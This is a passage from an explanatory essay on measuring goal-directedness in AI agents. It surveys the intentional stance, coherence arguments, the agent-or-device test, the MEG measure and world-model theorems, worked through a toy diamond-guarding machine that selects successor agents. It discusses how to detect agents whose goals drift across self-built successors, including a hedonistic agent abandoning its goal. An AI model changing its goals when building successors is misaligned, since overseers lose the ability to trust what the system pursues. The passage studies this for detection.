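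But this view requires someone to find U, which is easy in a program with labelled parts and hard in a trained neural network. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) described research into reverse-engineering such networks as in its infancy. Even finding U is not enough to predict the choice of successor, because the hedonistic agent that abandons U for D also starts with U in its code.

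The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different standard, by which we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. When we take the *intentional stance*, we predict what the system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. When we take the alternative, the *physical stance*, we predict it from the system's physical constitution and the laws of physics.

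*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses several examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful description, even when the network runs without searching through future moves. The two-line box resembles the thermostat, and N is more like AlphaGo.

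*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops part of this idea mathematically under the name "as-if agency", which applies to thermostats whether or not they are truly agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional and says that, in general, the same system can be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It also questions whether behaviour can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

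A third group considers the description empty or misleading. They criticise the *coherence argument*, which holds that a capable agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, since otherwise others could exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that such arguments don't imply that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense. If its utility function can assign value to whole sequences of events, the agent that pays for every swap may value that sequence of swaps.

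One reply is to specify in advance what the agent cares about. If only the diamond and the money count, paying to go round in a circle is a mistake. This seems right, but the description then gets its content from the specification, not from coherence. Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still point to pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, because an agent with incoherent preferences has reason to reform itself.

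Elliott Thornley objected to a different step in 2023. He argued that the theorems people cite don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than another option it could have had. The theorems assume *completeness*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirement that the agent can compare any two options. Suppose a machine guards a diamond and a painting and doesn't rank either above the other, even if somebody improves the diamond slightly. It might swap the improved diamond for the painting, then the painting for the ordinary diamond, and end up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. No single utility function captures its preferences, because the painting would have to score the same as both diamonds, even though the machine prefers the improved one.

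John Wentworth and David Lorell responded that such an agent can often do better by filling the gaps. Suppose the machine is equally likely to be offered a gain of 10 for the diamond and a loss of 1 for the painting, or the reverse. If it accepts only trades that harm neither, it will refuse both offers. By committing in advance to accept either, it can expect a gain of 4.5 for each object. It should therefore build a successor that makes these trades. This reply supports the view that repeated self-modification leads towards a utility function, but not that the function was fixed from the start, because the predecessor had none when it chose the successor.

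### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's question into a calculation. An observer starts with two classes of hypothesis about a system. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* acts to maximise some utility function, with occasional errors. Each class gives the system's outputs y a probability, which is an average over its members. If the observer considers the two classes equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

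$$P(\text{agent}\mid y)=\frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y)+M_d(y)}$$

where M_g(y) is the probability from the agents and M_d(y) the probability from the devices. The function u^π gets no special advantage here, because the observer has to choose the utility functions and their weights before seeing the behaviour.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted to what was in front of them and to their own last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of each class's probability, so the class with the lower number is the better explanation.

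| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The slow route still counts as an agent's, because the triangle was unlikely to reach the balloon by accident. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing it as an agent with a fixed goal explained this badly (92.1), and describing it as a device explained it better (64.5). Describing it as an agent that could change its goal explained it much better than either (30.3). The method can therefore provide evidence that a system has goals and that they are not fixed.

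The verdict depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. A fifth goal, such as staying near the walls, might have changed the result for the fourth row. For the diamond machine, suppose the only agent hypothesis is U, with a prior of 0.1, and the device hypotheses are the four rules from readings to actions, all equally likely. Once the observer has seen the right response to each reading, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds never change after that, because one of the four devices predicts every later night as well as U does. The two-line box gets the same odds.

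*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grids. The paper reports experiments in more complex environments and uses a measure based partly on a policy's internal workings.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues ask how far a system pursues a goal, instead of sorting systems into two classes. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is based on how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues U than by guessing at random. The predictor must not assume that the system is competent, so it considers every level of competence. For a single decision, with k possible actions a after a percept x, the definition comes to

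$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\,E_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(a\mid x)-\log\tfrac1k\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid x)\propto e^{\beta E[U\mid a,x]}$$

The number β sets how competent the predicted system is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably.

In their example, a mouse goes towards cheese with probability 0.8. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction also gives 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum with two actions.

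The same calculation for the diamond machine's policies, with the original camera and a prior of 0.1, gives the following:

| Policy | Expected U | MEG for U |
|---|---|---|
| Lock down on "alarm" (A) | 0.954 | 0.69 |
| Do nothing (D) | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Always lock down (E and F) | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Lock down on "quiet" | 0.746 | 0.69 |

The last policy scores as high as A because it is the worst possible by U, and a policy is as unlikely to be the worst by accident as it is to be the best. MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than random. The bottom two scores would then be −0.12 and −0.69.

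If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG takes the highest score over a whole class of functions. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that this brings back the triviality problem, because with a rich enough class, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They avoid this by letting the observer choose variables that exclude the actions, and mention a penalty for complicated functions as an alternative. Excluding the actions isn't enough for the diamond, because each of the four policies is uniquely optimal for some function of the diamond's condition, so all four score 0.69.

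A related difficulty appeared in their experiments, where an agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff to reach a goal area. As they enlarged the area from one square to four, the task got easier and the score for the true goal fell, because success became weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But the score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so appeared to want only those. The measure also depends on the situations in which one observes the system, and a goal that predicts its behaviour well in familiar situations may fail in new ones.

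A further theorem shows that if a system can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, and the system and target are otherwise unrelated, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. The predecessor affects the diamond only through its choice of successor. By this measure, it therefore appears at least as goal-directed towards putting B in charge as towards keeping the diamond safe. To separate the two goals, an observer has to change the circumstances, for example by breaking B's camera and seeing whether the predecessor still builds B.

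### Does competence require beliefs about the world?

Good performance may show that an agent has beliefs, even if nobody can look inside it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind for agents that can take on many different goals. Their theorem requires a world that the agent observes fully. The world must have finitely many states and unchanging probabilities, the agent must have at least two actions, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent has to follow a deterministic policy. For every goal of up to n successive steps, with n above 1, it must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

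$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.1, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of either-or goals, such as "at most 8 successes in the next 100 attempts, or more than 8". Its first action commits it to one side. As the threshold rises, a competent agent switches sides near the number of successes it should expect, so the switching point gives an estimate of P. In experiments on a random world with 20 states, the method recovered P with low average error even though the agent failed some goals completely.

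If an agent is competent only at goals about the next state, its policy may reveal nothing about P, since an optimal policy for such goals can be consistent with any P. Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem shows a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. They contrast their result with theorems like Savage's, which can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random.

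If the agent is competent according to its own model rather than the true probabilities, the same procedure recovers that model. This could distinguish E from F, which both always lock down, but for different reasons. If both could take on goals about the number of thefts, the procedure would recover a theft rate of 0.7 from E's choices and 0.1 from F's. But the theorem doesn't apply to the diamond machine, because the machine has only one goal, it can't see the state of the vault, and no action brings the diamond back once a thief has taken it.

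Cifuentes removes two of the conditions, extending the result to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to worlds that the agent observes only partially. The result holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals refer to real states and have no deadline. The agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts, and needs knowledge only for its first choice between the two sides. If the goals refer to observations instead, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a cost for delay might make his result false.

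Partial observability also makes memory important. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. The agent's *regret* is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible, and he needs this to be low only on average over the bets. Suppose two histories end in the same percept, and that for some bet the probability of winning is at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish them, it must make mistakes. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories and bet is of this kind. Then

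$$\text{average regret}\;\ge\;\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

For example, suppose the diamond machine takes two independent readings and then bets on whether the morning inspection will show that a thief came. Its belief that a thief came is 0.9 after two alarms but 0.1 after "quiet" and then "alarm". A machine that remembers only the last reading must bet the same way in both cases, so its average regret is at least 0.44. To do better, the machine needs to store something like a belief state.

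Simple bets don't reveal an agent's exact probabilities. An agent that gives a theft a probability of 0.1 and one that gives it 0.3 will both bet against it, and Nayebi proves that the same bets can be optimal in two worlds with different probabilities. An observer can recover the probabilities by asking the agent to choose between each bet and lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries per bet and an average regret of 0.001, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most about 0.07.

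As Nayebi stresses, these requirements depend on the tasks, because an agent need not draw distinctions that no task tests. The two-line box does its job perfectly with no memory. The theorems also don't explain where U comes from, because in each of them someone other than the agent sets the goals. They support the claim that a broadly capable successor carries something like a prior and a belief state, but not the claim that it carries its predecessor's goal.

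### Predicting which successors an agent rejects

The choice of successors gives an observer more evidence than a single night in the vault. Under the predecessor's U and prior, B ranks first and A second, C and D tie for third, and E and F tie for last. Only four of the 720 possible rankings of six candidates fit this order, since each tie can be broken either way. If the observer writes down U and the prior in advance and the ranking fits, the evidence favours them by 180 to 1 over the hypothesis that the ranking is arbitrary. Coherence alone would not have predicted this ranking, because none of the 720 is circular and so coherence rules none of them out.

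The observer doesn't have to wait for the predecessor to build anything. If its selection procedure is a program, the observer can run it on descriptions of candidates that nobody will ever build. Some offers are especially useful because they separate U from its rivals:

| Offer | Maximises expected U | Wants "quiet" readings | Hedonistic, starting with U |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or A, if fitting B's camera costs 0.02 of expected U | B | B | B |
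| B or A, if fitting it costs 0.03 | A | B | A |
| C or A | A | C | A |
| D or A | A | No preference | D |
| D, or a version of D that throws the diamond away | D | No preference | No preference |

The first two rows follow from the value of B's camera, which is 0.0234. An observer who knew only that the predecessor prefers B to A could construct many functions that fit this preference, but most of them would put the switch somewhere else.

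If the predecessor builds D when it could have built A, that is evidence that it does not choose by expected U. The last row then helps to show what went wrong. A machine that wants to do nothing all night would still reject the version that throws the diamond away, whereas the hedonistic machine would be indifferent.

A choice of E over A is weaker evidence by itself, because with U and a prior above about 0.69, always locking down is the best policy. But if the predecessor has guarded the vault itself, with the same camera, and done nothing on "quiet", then with U its prior must have been below about 0.69. If it learned nothing new before choosing E, no single prior explains both decisions. Changing U as well doesn't help unless the new function makes the two policies exactly equal in value or depends on who is guarding the vault.

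U and the prior can't explain a preference between E and F for a job that lasts a single night. For a longer job, the version of E that can learn has higher expected utility than F under U and the prior, so a predecessor that keeps choosing F probably has values that differ from U in the same way as F's.

The inheritance claim needs the same tests at every handover. If B later chooses its own successor, the original U and prior, updated on what B has observed, should predict which candidates B rejects. One bad choice in ten may be a mistake. But if a chooser with a fixed U makes mistakes 5% of the time, independently, the chance that its last five choices are all wrong is about 3 in 10 million, so a change of goal would explain five such errors far better. The observer also has to check each agent in the chain separately, because the predecessor's choice of W fits U but W's payment to the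 watchman does not.
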